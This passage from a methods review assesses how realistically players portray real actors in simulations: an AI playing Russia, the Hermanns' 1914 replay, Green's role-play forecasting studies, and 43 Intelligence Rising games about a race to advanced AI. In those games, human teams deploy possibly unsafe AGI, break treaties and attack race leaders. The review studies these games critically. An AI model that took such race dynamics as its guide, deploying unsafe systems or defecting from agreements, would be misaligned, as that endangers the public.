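The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then wrote opinions on whether the AI had behaved like Russia. Wolfe reports their judgements without scores. They recognised its use of ambiguity, deniability and legal pretexts as Russian, but many found it too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a theatrical show of force, and never tried private pressure on another head of state. Its plans also ran too smoothly, with none of the corruption, confusion and bad information that trouble real Russian operations.

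Reviews like these are good at finding errors. The AI offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, though Russia exports none to Poland. It based a "safety zone" on a maritime convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, does not provide for one. The designers had also left Russia's military intelligence service out of the prompt, which may have made the AI less aggressive. Anyone can check such points without relying on a theory of Putin's character.

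The verdict that the AI was too rational is harder to assess. The prompt penalised escalation, which partly explains the AI's caution, as Wolfe recognises. Five turns is also a small sample. If Russian leaders made a shocking gesture in one crisis move out of ten, a player who imitated them perfectly would still make none in five moves 59% of the time. If they made one in four moves out of ten, that would happen 8% of the time. The specialists' criticism therefore depends on how often they think Russia makes such gestures, and Wolfe reports no estimates.

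A plausibility rating measures how well a portrayal fits the rater's picture of the actor, so it is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the picture is accurate. Bundy and McNamara were as well placed as anyone in Washington to judge the SIGMA games, and they rejected results that the war soon confirmed. A move can also be plausible but unlikely. Raters might have found several quite different Russian responses to the boarding realistic, though Russia could have chosen only one.

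No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so the reviews do not show whether the AI did better or worse than people would have. The reviewers also knew they were judging a machine, and any who expected machines to be logical may have been quick to judge this one logical.

Wolfe proposes giving the AI a profile of the Russian leader, including how humiliation might provoke a disproportionate response. This could correct a real omission or introduce a caricature. Either way, specialists who already see Putin like that would probably rate the new version as more plausible. A better check would be to show reviewers an unlabeled mix of moves by the AI, moves by human experts and disguised decisions by the Russian government. If the reviewers also found the real decisions implausible, their opinion of the AI would be weak evidence of how realistically it behaves.

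## Tests against decisions already known: the 1914 crisis and later conflicts

Disguised past decisions can test players as well as reviewers. An organiser changes the names in a real conflict, assigns the roles and compares the players' choices with what happened. Nobody has to judge whether a move seems plausible, and players who do not recognise the conflict cannot copy the historical decisions.

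A game based on a past conflict has to disguise it enough that players don't recognize it and remember how it ended, without changing the decision they face. Language models are especially hard to test this way because their training data contain far more history than any student knows.

A single conflict also proves little, because it happened only once and could have ended differently. Suppose the crisis of 1914 had a 40% chance of ending in a general war. Players who behaved exactly like the real leaders would then avoid war in about 60% of runs. Players who went to war every time would be less realistic, even though their results always matched the record. Researchers therefore need to test many conflicts, or compare something more detailed than whether war broke out.

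### Replaying July 1914

Charles and Margaret Hermann's *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (1967) describes two trial runs that students played at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961. The runs used the Inter-Nation Simulation, in which players govern countries whose strength and resources have set numerical values. The US Navy paid for the work.

The Hermanns wanted players to resemble the leaders of 1914 in personality. They chose leaders for their influence on events, regardless of rank. For France they picked Philippe Berthelot, a foreign ministry official, because his superiors were away in Russia in July and the acting foreign minister was a novice who relied on him. For Austria-Hungary they passed over Emperor Franz Joseph, who was old and recovering from a serious illness. Instead they used Conrad, the army's chief of staff, partly because more material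 about him was available. They then searched writings by and about each leader for traits that standard personality tests measure, so they could look for students with similar traits.

This matching was rough, because the Hermanns had only small samples of text for each leader and no second coder checked their reading. A student might also be as impulsive as Conrad but would not have his career or his beliefs about Serbia, which may have mattered more than his temperament.

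The Hermanns gave players real diplomatic messages from 1914, with identifying details masked to hide the history. Neither the messages nor the simulation included explicit geography, which may have changed the decision. Germany's generals were in a hurry in 1914 because they expected to fight France and Russia at once, on opposite borders. A student who did not know that the country lay between two enemies would have had less reason to hurry.

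Some participants recognized the 1914 crisis despite the disguise. After the runs, the Hermanns gave participants a list of historical events and asked how closely each resembled the simulation. Six of the nine messengers saw a resemblance to the First World War, and one messenger seems to have pointed it out to several people near the end of one run. The list may have prompted some of these answers, since most participants ticked several events.

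It is also unclear how closely the simulation should have to match the real events. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation, cancelled it and ordered it again within two days, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Students could have reached a general war by a different route, or repeated most of these steps and then pulled back. Serbia, which Austria-Hungary attacked, was not one of the five countries in the simulation.

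Two runs were too few to settle much in any case. Even if both had ended in a general war, the result would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of war as low as 22%. The Hermanns acknowledged this. They offered the work as an example of how to evaluate a simulation and hesitated to publish it at all. By 1967 nobody had carried out a fuller set of historical runs.

Messages provide more to compare than a single outcome does. The Hermanns had coders rate the students' messages for hostility and for statements about capability, and the coders mostly agreed with one another. Dina Zinnes made a broader comparison in *A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data* (1966), testing hypotheses about hostility on the documents of 1914 and on messages from other runs of the Inter-Nation Simulation. Those runs dealt with the spread of nuclear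 weapons, and nobody in them was trying to reproduce 1914.

Zinnes's method can show whether people in a simulation and leaders in a crisis follow the same general patterns, but it is a weak test of role fidelity. If both groups answered hostile messages with more hostility, that might only show that most people respond that way. The choice of countries can also affect the result. The Hermanns used Zinnes's 1914 data for one of their own tests and noted that her similar test, which included Serbia, found nothing significant.

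### Students on a steel company's board

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used more conflicts and many more players. It compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts. In the first, 933 people, mostly university students, acted out the conflicts in groups and produced 158 decisions. In the second, 290 people read about a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. In the third, 21 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, made 99 predictions from the same material. Much of the data for the first two methods came from earlier experiments by Armstrong and his colleagues, including the Panalba drug case.

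One of the conflicts took place inside British Steel, which Green called Zenith in his description. Its managers disagreed about whether to buy two new steel plants, one or none. Green based the description on a television documentary about the real decision. A professor who had worked for one of the managers told him it was accurate.

Seventeen groups of ten students played the company's policy committee. Each student read a single role before reading about the conflict, then put on a badge with the character's name and position. The chairman called a meeting, and the others could lobby one another beforehand. They could improvise if they stayed in character and kept to the facts in the description. Some groups had about half an hour and others an hour. Each group then picked the option on the list that matched its decision.

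British Steel bought two plants, and 10 of the 17 groups (59%) chose the same option. If each group had picked at random among the three options, it would have been right 33% of the time, and at least 10 of the 17 would have been right only about 3% of the time. Of the people who only read the material, 29% chose correctly, compared with 22% of the game theorists, most of whom expected the company to buy no plants.

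Green also tried a simple version of the Hermanns' casting. In eight groups, he made "natural leaders" chairmen and gave the financial and planning roles to students who were good with numbers. In the other nine, he assigned the roles at random. Five groups of each kind matched the real decision. There was no sign that casting helped, though there were too few groups to rule out an effect.

This result is encouraging for anyone who runs AI games. The students had never run a steel company, yet most groups made a choice that outsiders reasoning about the company usually failed to predict.

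### Eight conflicts and the rate expected by chance

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped Panalba, because the drug company's board had faced no opponent. These are the combined results, with the share of correct predictions for each method:

| Conflict | Chance | Novices' own judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
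|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| British Steel considers new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
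| Iraq and Syria quarrel over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

The role-players made 105 of these predictions, but the number of conflicts matters more because every group that played the same conflict read the same description, and a misleading one would have misled them all. Still, the role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256.

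Few people would have expected these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

The average covers a wide range, from 29% for the artists' dispute to 90% for the river dispute, and someone who runs a game about a new kind of conflict cannot know in advance where in that range it will fall. Repeating the game helps, because the role-players' most common decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with only three for the game theorists' most common prediction. The exception was the artists' dispute, in which the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands and the groups' most common decision was similar but not the same. One play of an AI game is therefore much weaker evidence than ten plays that mostly end the same way.

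Chance is also a weak benchmark. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973), in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, argue that it may not be the relevant one, and that researchers should also consider other available forecasting methods. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, includes one such method. Forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time. Role-playing was 17 percentage points more accurate than this method, compared with 34 points more accurate than chance. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson add that the accuracy a forecast needs depends on its use. An accuracy of 62% might be enough for a company to prepare for a rival's move, but few governments would sign an arms treaty based on it.

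The scoring also tests the group's decision rather than how accurately each player acts. In a pay dispute, a union team that is too timid and an employer team that is too generous could agree on exactly the real settlement, and the game would count as a success even though both teams acted unrealistically.

### The dispute over the Euphrates

Only one of the eight conflicts was between national governments. In 1975 Syria began to fill the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries massed troops on their border, and Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate. Players could choose whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would attack the dam, or Syria would release more water. Syria released more water, as nine of the ten groups had predicted.

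The result is impressive, but how much of it came from playing the roles well is unclear. Students who dislike war would have settled the dispute however well or badly they understood Iraq or Syria. About half of the people who only read the description also expected a settlement. None of the eight conflicts ended in war, so they cannot show whether role-players would reproduce a government's decision to start one.

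The football dispute is some evidence that role-players do not simply drift towards agreement. The real players went on strike for most of the season, and 60% of the role-playing groups predicted a strike that long, compared with 13% of the people who relied on their own judgement. But the students may have found a strike easier to choose than a war, because it is much less terrible.

### Thinking about a role and acting it out

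Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested whether the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes helps when people only think about the roles. They asked participants to consider how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation before predicting that party's decision. The participants were 103 second-year university students and 27 students at a naval postgraduate school. Green and Armstrong counted the naval students as experts.

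The university students were right 33% of the time and the naval students 31%, while chance was 28%. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, they were right 60% of the time. Expertise alone did not help much either, since Green and Armstrong found in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that neither the 106 predictions by experts nor the 169 by novices were much better than guessing.

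Acting may work better because a role changes how people read the facts. Green cites an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995), who gave people identical material about a legal dispute after telling them which side's lawyer they would be. Each side's estimates of a fair judgment favoured its own client. Real lawyers and negotiators probably have the same bias, so role-players who acquire it resemble them more than someone who calmly considers both sides does.

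Interaction is another likely reason. A person thinking about a pay dispute has to imagine each offer and reply, and the moment when somebody loses patience, while a group can make the offers and see what happens. Green and Armstrong's comparison cannot separate these two explanations, because their role-players had both a side to take and an opponent to deal with. An experimenter could separate them by giving people one role each and asking for their predictions before they met the other side.

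An anecdote in Green's 2002 paper suggests that acting out a conflict can predict its outcome, but that participants may not believe the prediction. Before New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a rival, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the competing companies. The outcome was so unlike what they expected from the market that they ignored it. One of Contact's managers later said the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". He was speaking with hindsight, and companies have little reason to mention role-plays that fail. But the case resembles the Vietnam games, whose forecasts about Hanoi also failed to persuade senior players.

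In free-form games, the control team usually has to think about what other parties would do rather than act out their roles. In RAND's European games, for example, a few organisers reasoned out what the allied countries would do. If they were no better at this than Green and Armstrong's participants, those countries' moves were close to guesses. An AI game in which the control team decides how investors, courts or the public respond has the same weakness, even if the companies' teams play their roles well.

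The phrase "predicted strategy" may cause similar trouble, because it comes close to asking players for a forecast and could have kept them from fully taking on the role. Green, by contrast, told his players to adopt a role and stay in character. An experiment like Green's could test whether the wording makes a difference by giving each instruction to half of the groups.

### Objections and answers

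Green's 2002 paper appeared with commentaries, and he answered them in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002). He argued that none of the criticisms threatened his conclusion that people should prefer role-playing to game theory and to their own judgement. In his commentary, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong argued that the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. Armstrong was not independent of the study, since he had run many of the role-plays in Green's data.

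Two other commentaries, by Ido Erev and colleagues and by Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green looked for the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast, which included struggles over shared resources, responses to a new competitor and contests between a few parties who know one another well. The three conflicts he added in 2005 were of these kinds. Game theorists were right 39% of the time on the new conflicts, up from 26% on the earlier five, but the role-players were right 63% of the time.

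This evidence answers the objection about game theory better than the worry that matters for AI games. Green admitted that he could not show his eight conflicts were representative, and that he might have favoured conflicts that were easy to find information about. All eight had a few parties, a single main decision and a description short enough to read in minutes. Green's hit rates may not apply to a long race between secretive companies, which is a different kind of problem.

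Critics could also say that the game theorists never used game theory. Green asked them how they had made their predictions, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 for how far they applied it. The average was 2.2, and predictions with higher ratings were not statistically significantly more accurate. Green accepted in 2005 that formal models remained untested. The role-players' advantage over chance was tested, however, and does not depend on what the game theorists did.

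The fixed list of possible decisions is a bigger problem. For six of the eight conflicts, somebody wrote the list after the conflict had ended. A person who knows the outcome will include it and may describe it more carefully than the alternatives. But role-players did better on the two conflicts whose lists were written earlier, which suggests that hindsight did not produce their success. They were right 60% of the time in the football dispute and 82% in the nurses' dispute, an average of 71%, compared with 59% for the other six. People who relied on their own judgement chose from the same lists, so a list that favoured the actual outcome should have helped them too.

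Green checked whether the strict scoring had distorted the comparison. Five raters who knew the real outcomes scored every option from 0 to 10 for its usefulness as a forecast. In three conflicts, no option got full marks from most of the raters. For the Euphrates, one rater objected that the option counted as correct implied that Iraq would get enough water, which the real agreement did not state. The role-players' choices averaged 6.6, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists' and 4.1 for options picked at random. The raters agreed with one another only modestly, but role-playing scored highest in every conflict.

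Neither answer shows how often free-form players, who have no list, would come up with the real decision. The 62% hit rate came from players choosing among three to six realistic options, and seeing the options gives them some of the knowledge that portrayal accuracy requires. Free-form players have to think of the options themselves and could miss the real one. For example, an outsider listing the possible endings of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 might well have left out a secret promise about missiles in Turkey.

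A smaller doubt is that Green counted some predictions as decisions. When groups ran out of time, Green asked their members what decision they thought the group would have reached. In the nurses' dispute, two groups that included experienced negotiators, managers and mediators had not reached an agreement after an hour and a half. Both then named the correct outcome, and Green counted them as successes. Leaving them out would only lower the success rate from 82% to 80%. The professionals' failure to settle may be more interesting, since they bargained for longer than the students.

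Independent replication would be more valuable than refining the scoring further. In 2005 Green found no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's, and the 60% figure from 2011 comes from the same two researchers. Green called for experiments on conflicts that are still unresolved. These conflicts would not need to be disguised, and nobody could write the outcome into the description or the list. Several groups could play the two sides of a current dispute between an AI company and a regulator, and the researchers could publish the groups' decisions before the real one is made.

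## Intelligence Rising: 43 games about an AI race

Green could compare his role-players' decisions with what really happened. Nobody can do that yet for Intelligence Rising, because its players act out a race to advanced AI that is still going on. We have to judge whether the players behave like real companies and governments by looking at how the game works, who played it and what players wrote about their own choices.

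Most of the evidence comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who reported on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They found that no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because it might be unsafe.

### How the game works

Most games have four teams, which play the United States, China and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A session usually takes about four hours and each round represents two years, according to the *Intelligence Rising* web page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

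Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. In every round, it takes two actions that it devises itself, at least one of them in public, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose.

The research projects form a technology tree with four levels. At the top level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a system that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of more specialised systems.

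On the introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers ask players to "embody the character and act as they may act". They also explain how the game can end:

- A team wins if one of its four scores is three points higher than anyone else's and stays that way for a full round.
- A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS.
- Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero.
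- Everyone loses if any team develops AGI or CAIS without enough safety measures.

A facilitator does the job of a control team. He rolls six-sided dice to resolve actions, where a five or six counts as a success, and tells the players what happened. A dice roll also determines whether a finished AGI or CAIS is safe. Facilitators have a lot of discretion, and they differed in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe, so a team choosing whether to wait could have faced different odds under different facilitators.

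### Who played and who kept notes

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about risks from AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, including 13 for student groups and university courses, seven for think tanks and other non-profits, and four for AI companies. Nearly half of all the games were in the United Kingdom.

In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. These players knew far more about AI than the general public, but they may not have known how a chief executive makes decisions. Avin and colleagues had found that many players of the earlier version lacked this knowledge.

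The evidence about what happened in the games comes from three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had also helped to design the game. They wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any games. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to complete a form describing the main events, but the three completed only 17 forms, covering 40% of the games. They also wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games.

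For the study, Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from his own games. Each facilitator separately answered three broad questions about lessons, recurring behaviour and how his own views had changed. Together, they then grouped the answers into themes. The findings are therefore mostly what three people remembered, and they had forms for fewer than half of the games. The study usually reports frequencies in words, such as "often" or "in quite a few games".

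Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators, as the game's designers, were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The three were also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks.

### How the races went

Companies usually raced. They told governments that safety was important while assigning most of their researchers to build more capable systems. Once advanced AI was close, they hurried to finish the missing safety research or tried to get governments to share the cost. Espionage was common. Several teams often completed radically transformative AI in the final round, and in quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from doing so. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly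 were rare, and parties often broke them.

Some of these patterns come directly from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and the facilitators then observed that governments were usually too slow. The designers also let China nationalise its companies but made the American team pass extra checks, representing opposition from Congress or the courts. China then found it easier to coordinate its AI development. Both rules may be realistic, but the results aren't evidence that they are.

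Broken agreements are harder to interpret. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could privately ask each of them whether it would comply or defect, and usually at least one defected. But if four signatories each independently had a 20% chance of defecting, at least one would defect in 59% of games, so agreements could often break down even if most teams kept their word. The facilitator's question may also have encouraged some teams to cheat when they would not otherwise have considered it.

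A summary of a game can leave out why players attacked the leader. The facilitator and three players later wrote about an online game, probably one of the 43, for people in an AI safety training programme. The teams had agreed to stop most research into more capable AI, but the Alphabet player decided to break the agreement and try for AGI. He meant to do the research in secret but did it openly because he did not understand how secret actions worked.

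China's player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until, he recalled, the facilitator told him that other countries would condone military force. He then attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. The facilitator later wrote that Alphabet's openness had been unrealistic. So the war began partly because a player misunderstood the rules, and a remark by the facilitator probably made it more violent. A list of recurring outcomes would show only that a government used force to stop the leader in the AI race.

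### Forty-three games without a delay

The finding about deployment has two advantages over the others. In almost all games, facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to delay, so teams did not deploy merely because nobody had thought of waiting. A team that refused to deploy at the climax of the game would also have been memorable, so the lack of written records is less worrying here than for more ordinary events.

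If the 43 games were independent and each had the same probability $p$ of a delay, the chance of seeing no delays would be $(1-p)^{43}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/43} \approx 0.067.$$

We could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of similar games would include a delay.

But the games do not meet these conditions. "Almost all" is fewer than 43, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not give the number of teams that faced the choice. A few games ended before anyone built radically transformative AI, while in others more than one team deployed it. The games were not independent either. Three people ran them under nearly the same rules and exchanged lessons as they went. Many of the players came from overlapping communities, too. The upper bound depends heavily on how many independent chances to delay the games really provided:

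| Independent chances to delay | When this number would be reasonable | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Every game gave one independent chance | 7% |
| 30 | Some games never reached the choice, or overlapped with others | 10% |
| 17 | Only games with a completed form count | 16% |
| 3 | The facilitator's way of presenting the choice determines the answer | 63% |

The last row is an extreme case, but the facilitator could well have made a difference. "Do you want to delay?" sounds like a serious question if he has just described the danger, but it may sound like a formality if the dice are already on the table and everyone is waiting for the ending.

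It is also unclear what counts as a delay. No players slowed down when the most advanced AI was ready, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams sometimes paused development before reaching AGI or CAIS, which gave them time to verify the AI's safety and often prevented a catastrophe. The researchers thought such caution was "perhaps less realistic".

The online game with the attack on Alphabet may be an exception. According to the facilitator's account, China had gained a decisive advantage by the end, and it chose to develop CAIS and spend years checking its safety before fully deploying it. Most people would call that delaying deployment for safety. The facilitators may have left it out because China planned the checks from the start instead of stopping at the last moment. Either way, China did these checks after it had defeated its rivals, which suggests that competition was a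 large part of why other teams didn't delay.

We could not infer from even a perfect count how often real companies would delay, because a player asked to imitate a company may choose whatever the company would most probably do. Suppose every team believed that a real company would deploy 70% of the time. If each team chose the more likely option, all 43 would deploy, even though the players expected real companies to delay 30% of the time.

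The free-form version of the game partly addressed this. Avin and colleagues suggested that about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. If players had believed that 10% of companies would delay, and had delayed that often, there would have been only about a 1% chance of seeing no delays in 43 independent games. The introductory slides for the later version do not include this instruction.

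### Incentives, scoring and beliefs about companies

Companies in the game have strong reasons to deploy advanced AI, because it could bring them money and power, rivals are close behind, and governments want the technology. If players deployed because they took these pressures seriously, they were adopting their roles. Many players had backgrounds that made them aware of AI safety, so deploying went against what we would expect them to want, which seems to support this explanation.

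But people who worry about AI safety can still want to deploy. In the online game, the Alphabet player reasoned that his company had the most researchers and had done the most safety work, so if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet. Someone could sincerely believe this outside the game too. Nobody recorded the players' own views on deployment beforehand, so we can't tell how many acted against them.

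The victory conditions gave teams another reason to deploy. Suppose a team's system has a 60% chance of being safe now and would have a 90% chance after another round of safety research. If a rival has a probability $r$ of winning in the meantime, waiting gives the team a $0.9(1-r)$ chance of winning, which is better than deploying immediately only if $r$ is below one third. In the final round, a team that only wants to win should deploy however small the chance that its system is safe, unless it is about to win in some other way.

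This is Rubel's problem of a game without a tomorrow, and it affects the decision that every team made the same way. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI in the final round. Falling stability may have added to the pressure, since everyone loses if it reaches zero. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

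The scoring also gives a team the same result, a failure to win, whether a rival safely develops AGI or the team's own AGI destroys the world. Real executives would presumably rather lose a race than die, and so would most players if they were deciding for themselves.

One player on the American team described experiencing this effect. He had helped to negotiate the agreement to stop research into more capable AI. Then China came close to winning on cyber power, so he let Alphabet break the agreement to develop cyber weapons, but Alphabet tried to build AGI instead. After China's attack, he supported Alphabet's final attempt to build AGI, although he knew that everyone would lose if the system was unsafe.

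He later wrote that he should have preferred another team's victory to a loss for everyone. He had realised this while playing, but thought acting on it would spoil a fun, competitive game. No president would risk human extinction for that reason. He also felt pressed by the rules, because when Alphabet announced its research, he had two minutes to respond and the United States had already used both of its actions for the round.

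This is only one player's account, but it shows that the scoring can lead players to act against their own values and to play their roles unrealistically. He wanted a version in which all the teams could win by cooperating.

Teams probably have reasons to race besides scoring. The designers added formal victory conditions when they moved the game online in 2020. Before that, Avin and colleagues found that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved risky. But the designers had made researchers scarce in that version, partly to create competition. Continuing research is also an easier choice than deploying a system that might kill everyone. The earlier games therefore suggest that players will race without formal victory conditions, but not that they would also refuse to stop at the end.

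Players may also have deployed because they believed that AI companies are reckless. They generally portrayed companies as less responsible than the American or Chinese government, especially near the end of the game. Many belonged to communities where people often worry that companies will neglect safety. If they arrived with this belief and acted on it, they played their roles faithfully, but the 43 games are then closer to an opinion poll about AI companies than to independent evidence of what companies would do.

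The four games for groups from AI companies could be a partial check, because their players probably knew more about how such companies work. None of their teams delayed deployment either. But four games are too few to show much, and these players faced the same victory conditions as everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also do not report whether the employees played companies or governments.

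The victory conditions seem the best single explanation for the lack of delays in the final round, since they made deployment the winning move however dangerous the system was. We can't separate the effect of a company's incentives from the effect of players' beliefs about companies using these reports. As with the twenty imaginary teams, more games under the same rules would not help us separate them.

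The facilitators could learn more by asking each member of the deploying team three private questions before the team decides. Would you deploy this system if the choice were really yours? How likely is it that the real company would deploy it? Would you make the same choice if nobody could win the game? The questions would take a few minutes and require no new rules.

Comparing versions of the game would also help. In 2023 the designers introduced a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of their study. If teams that had the policy tree delayed deployment more often under the same victory conditions, the lack of good policy options would partly explain the results of the 43 games.

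### When players' own preferences showed

In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suggest that this could reflect a player's personal bias or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Knowing which teams did it would help decide between these explanations. If it was usually the same government or company, the role probably explains it, but if it was whichever team had a safety researcher, that player's own preferences probably explain it.

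Players with technical backgrounds also often concentrated on research breakthroughs and new capabilities, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets. If players were following their own interests, they failed to adopt their roles. But they may have been trying to play their roles and relying on the part they understood best. For example, an engineer playing a president may neglect Congress because he does not know what Congress can do.

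The online game provides clearer evidence of personal preferences. The player who took China expected before the game that the others would be kind people who cared about making AGI safe and wanted a happy ending. He asked for China so that he could exploit this. He negotiated over safety while secretly building up cyber power, and this worked well. He had predicted the American team's behaviour from the sort of people who attended the training programme, without needing any knowledge of American foreign policy.

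The American player's account supports this prediction. He wrote that he kept switching between trying to model a Harris administration and playing an altruist who had somehow got into government. He was enthusiastic about cooperation early on because he personally liked it, since nothing in the game rewarded it.

Players' preferences were visible in these ways, even though no team delayed deployment, because the game gives players much more freedom early on. They can propose treaties, found institutions and decide what their government cares about. By the end they have a yes-or-no choice, a rival close behind and a rule that rewards only deploying, so someone who has played as an altruist until then can still deploy a dangerous system.

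### China, American presidents and confidence

The players came mostly from Europe and the United States. The facilitators noticed that many of them were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. As public knowledge of AI grew over the years, the facilitators saw players become more confident in their roles, but were unsure whether their portrayals also became more accurate. A player who has read a lot about AI may be more willing to speak for the Chinese leadership without knowing any more about China.

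Players usually portrayed China as predictable and at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. The Chinese government and company teams often sat at the same table and planned together for most of the game, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate.

This portrayal could be accurate, but Western players who care about AI safety may have mirror-imaged, attributing their own concerns to Chinese leaders. They may also have relied on a stereotype by treating a government and a large private company as one actor. The person who played China in the online game thought his moves roughly resembled those of Chinese officials. But he thought he had been too concerned with China's influence abroad, and guessed that real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home.

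The accuracy of this portrayal matters because the facilitators drew conclusions from it. Over the years, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They reason that losing the race would still be far better than a global catastrophe, which is true regardless of how players portray China. But they also report that when China won, teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. This is a reason to expect the same of a real Chinese victory only if the players portrayed China accurately.

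Players also had difficulty adapting to a new American president. The game holds a presidential election every two rounds, decided partly by dice. When the presidency changes party, the same players have to pursue very different goals. The facilitators found that even American citizens were not good at making this switch quickly.

This weakens one of the game's main findings. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements, but the extent depended on how players portrayed the new president. The facilitators thought these differences reflected real uncertainty about what such a president would do, but they could equally reflect the players' trouble with the role. After two hours pursuing a Democratic president's treaty, players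 may exaggerate the break to show that they are now playing someone else, or carry on much as before because they still like the treaty.

American players get constant news about both parties and have lived under presidents from each. Few of the players can have known as much about China's leaders or the people who run Tencent. If players struggled to portray an American president, their portrayals of less familiar leaders deserve even less trust, however fluent they sounded.

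### Missing companies and missing surveys

The game also concentrates on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups appear only as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider this a limitation, because small companies were producing many of the most innovative systems. The designers included Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI. But a company that depends entirely on AI may have stronger reasons to deploy quickly than one with a profitable software business to protect, so even an accurate portrayal of Microsoft might not show how OpenAI would behave.

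The company teams are also small. Most have two or three players, who usually represent the chief executive and other senior managers. Who sits on a board can matter a great deal, as it did in Armstrong's drug-company exercise. An Intelligence Rising company could include a head of safety with the power to block deployment, or a director who represents the public. If teams with these roles began to delay, the earlier results would reflect the missing roles more than the behavior of AI companies in general.

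The designers were more successful in forecasting the technology. To prepare players for surprises, they made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and later found the faster pace more accurate than their estimates. This makes the scenario more credible, but it does not make the players' decisions more realistic.

Running so many games also made the facilitators much more worried that a race could lead to war, and they described experiencing rapid AI progress in the game as "visceral". This may be the effect of vividness that Levine warned about. Each facilitator had run at least 15 games and so had seen far more variety than most players do, but the games shared the same rules and usually the same few teams. A facilitator could therefore see the runner-up attack many times without learning whether a real government would.

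The designers have also surveyed players before and after each exercise and observed them during play, according to CSER, which promises publications based on this evidence. In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that a separate study, using surveys and interviews, was still under way. It was designed to measure how the game influences players, not whether they act realistically. But the surveys could help answer both questions if they asked players beforehand whether they would deploy a risky system.

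## The AI Futures Project and RAND exercises on advanced AI

The designers of Intelligence Rising asked players to act as their characters might, but other organisers sometimes ask for something different. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has run games in which one government is deliberately played as wiser than the players expect the real one to be. RAND gives its players seats on a committee that advises the American president, but does not ask them to imitate any real official. Of two smaller exercises, one gave companies their own team in a military crisis, and the other had animal-welfare leaders play governments and AI companies.

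Nobody appears to have compared the players' choices with a real decision in any of these exercises. The players also differed in how well they knew their roles:

| Exercise | Roles with a real counterpart | Had the players done the job? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project games | Governments, AI companies and the AI safety community, but not the superhuman AI | Some had related experience, but nobody has been a superhuman AI |
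| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Members of the Principals Committee | 7 of 50 were current or former principals |
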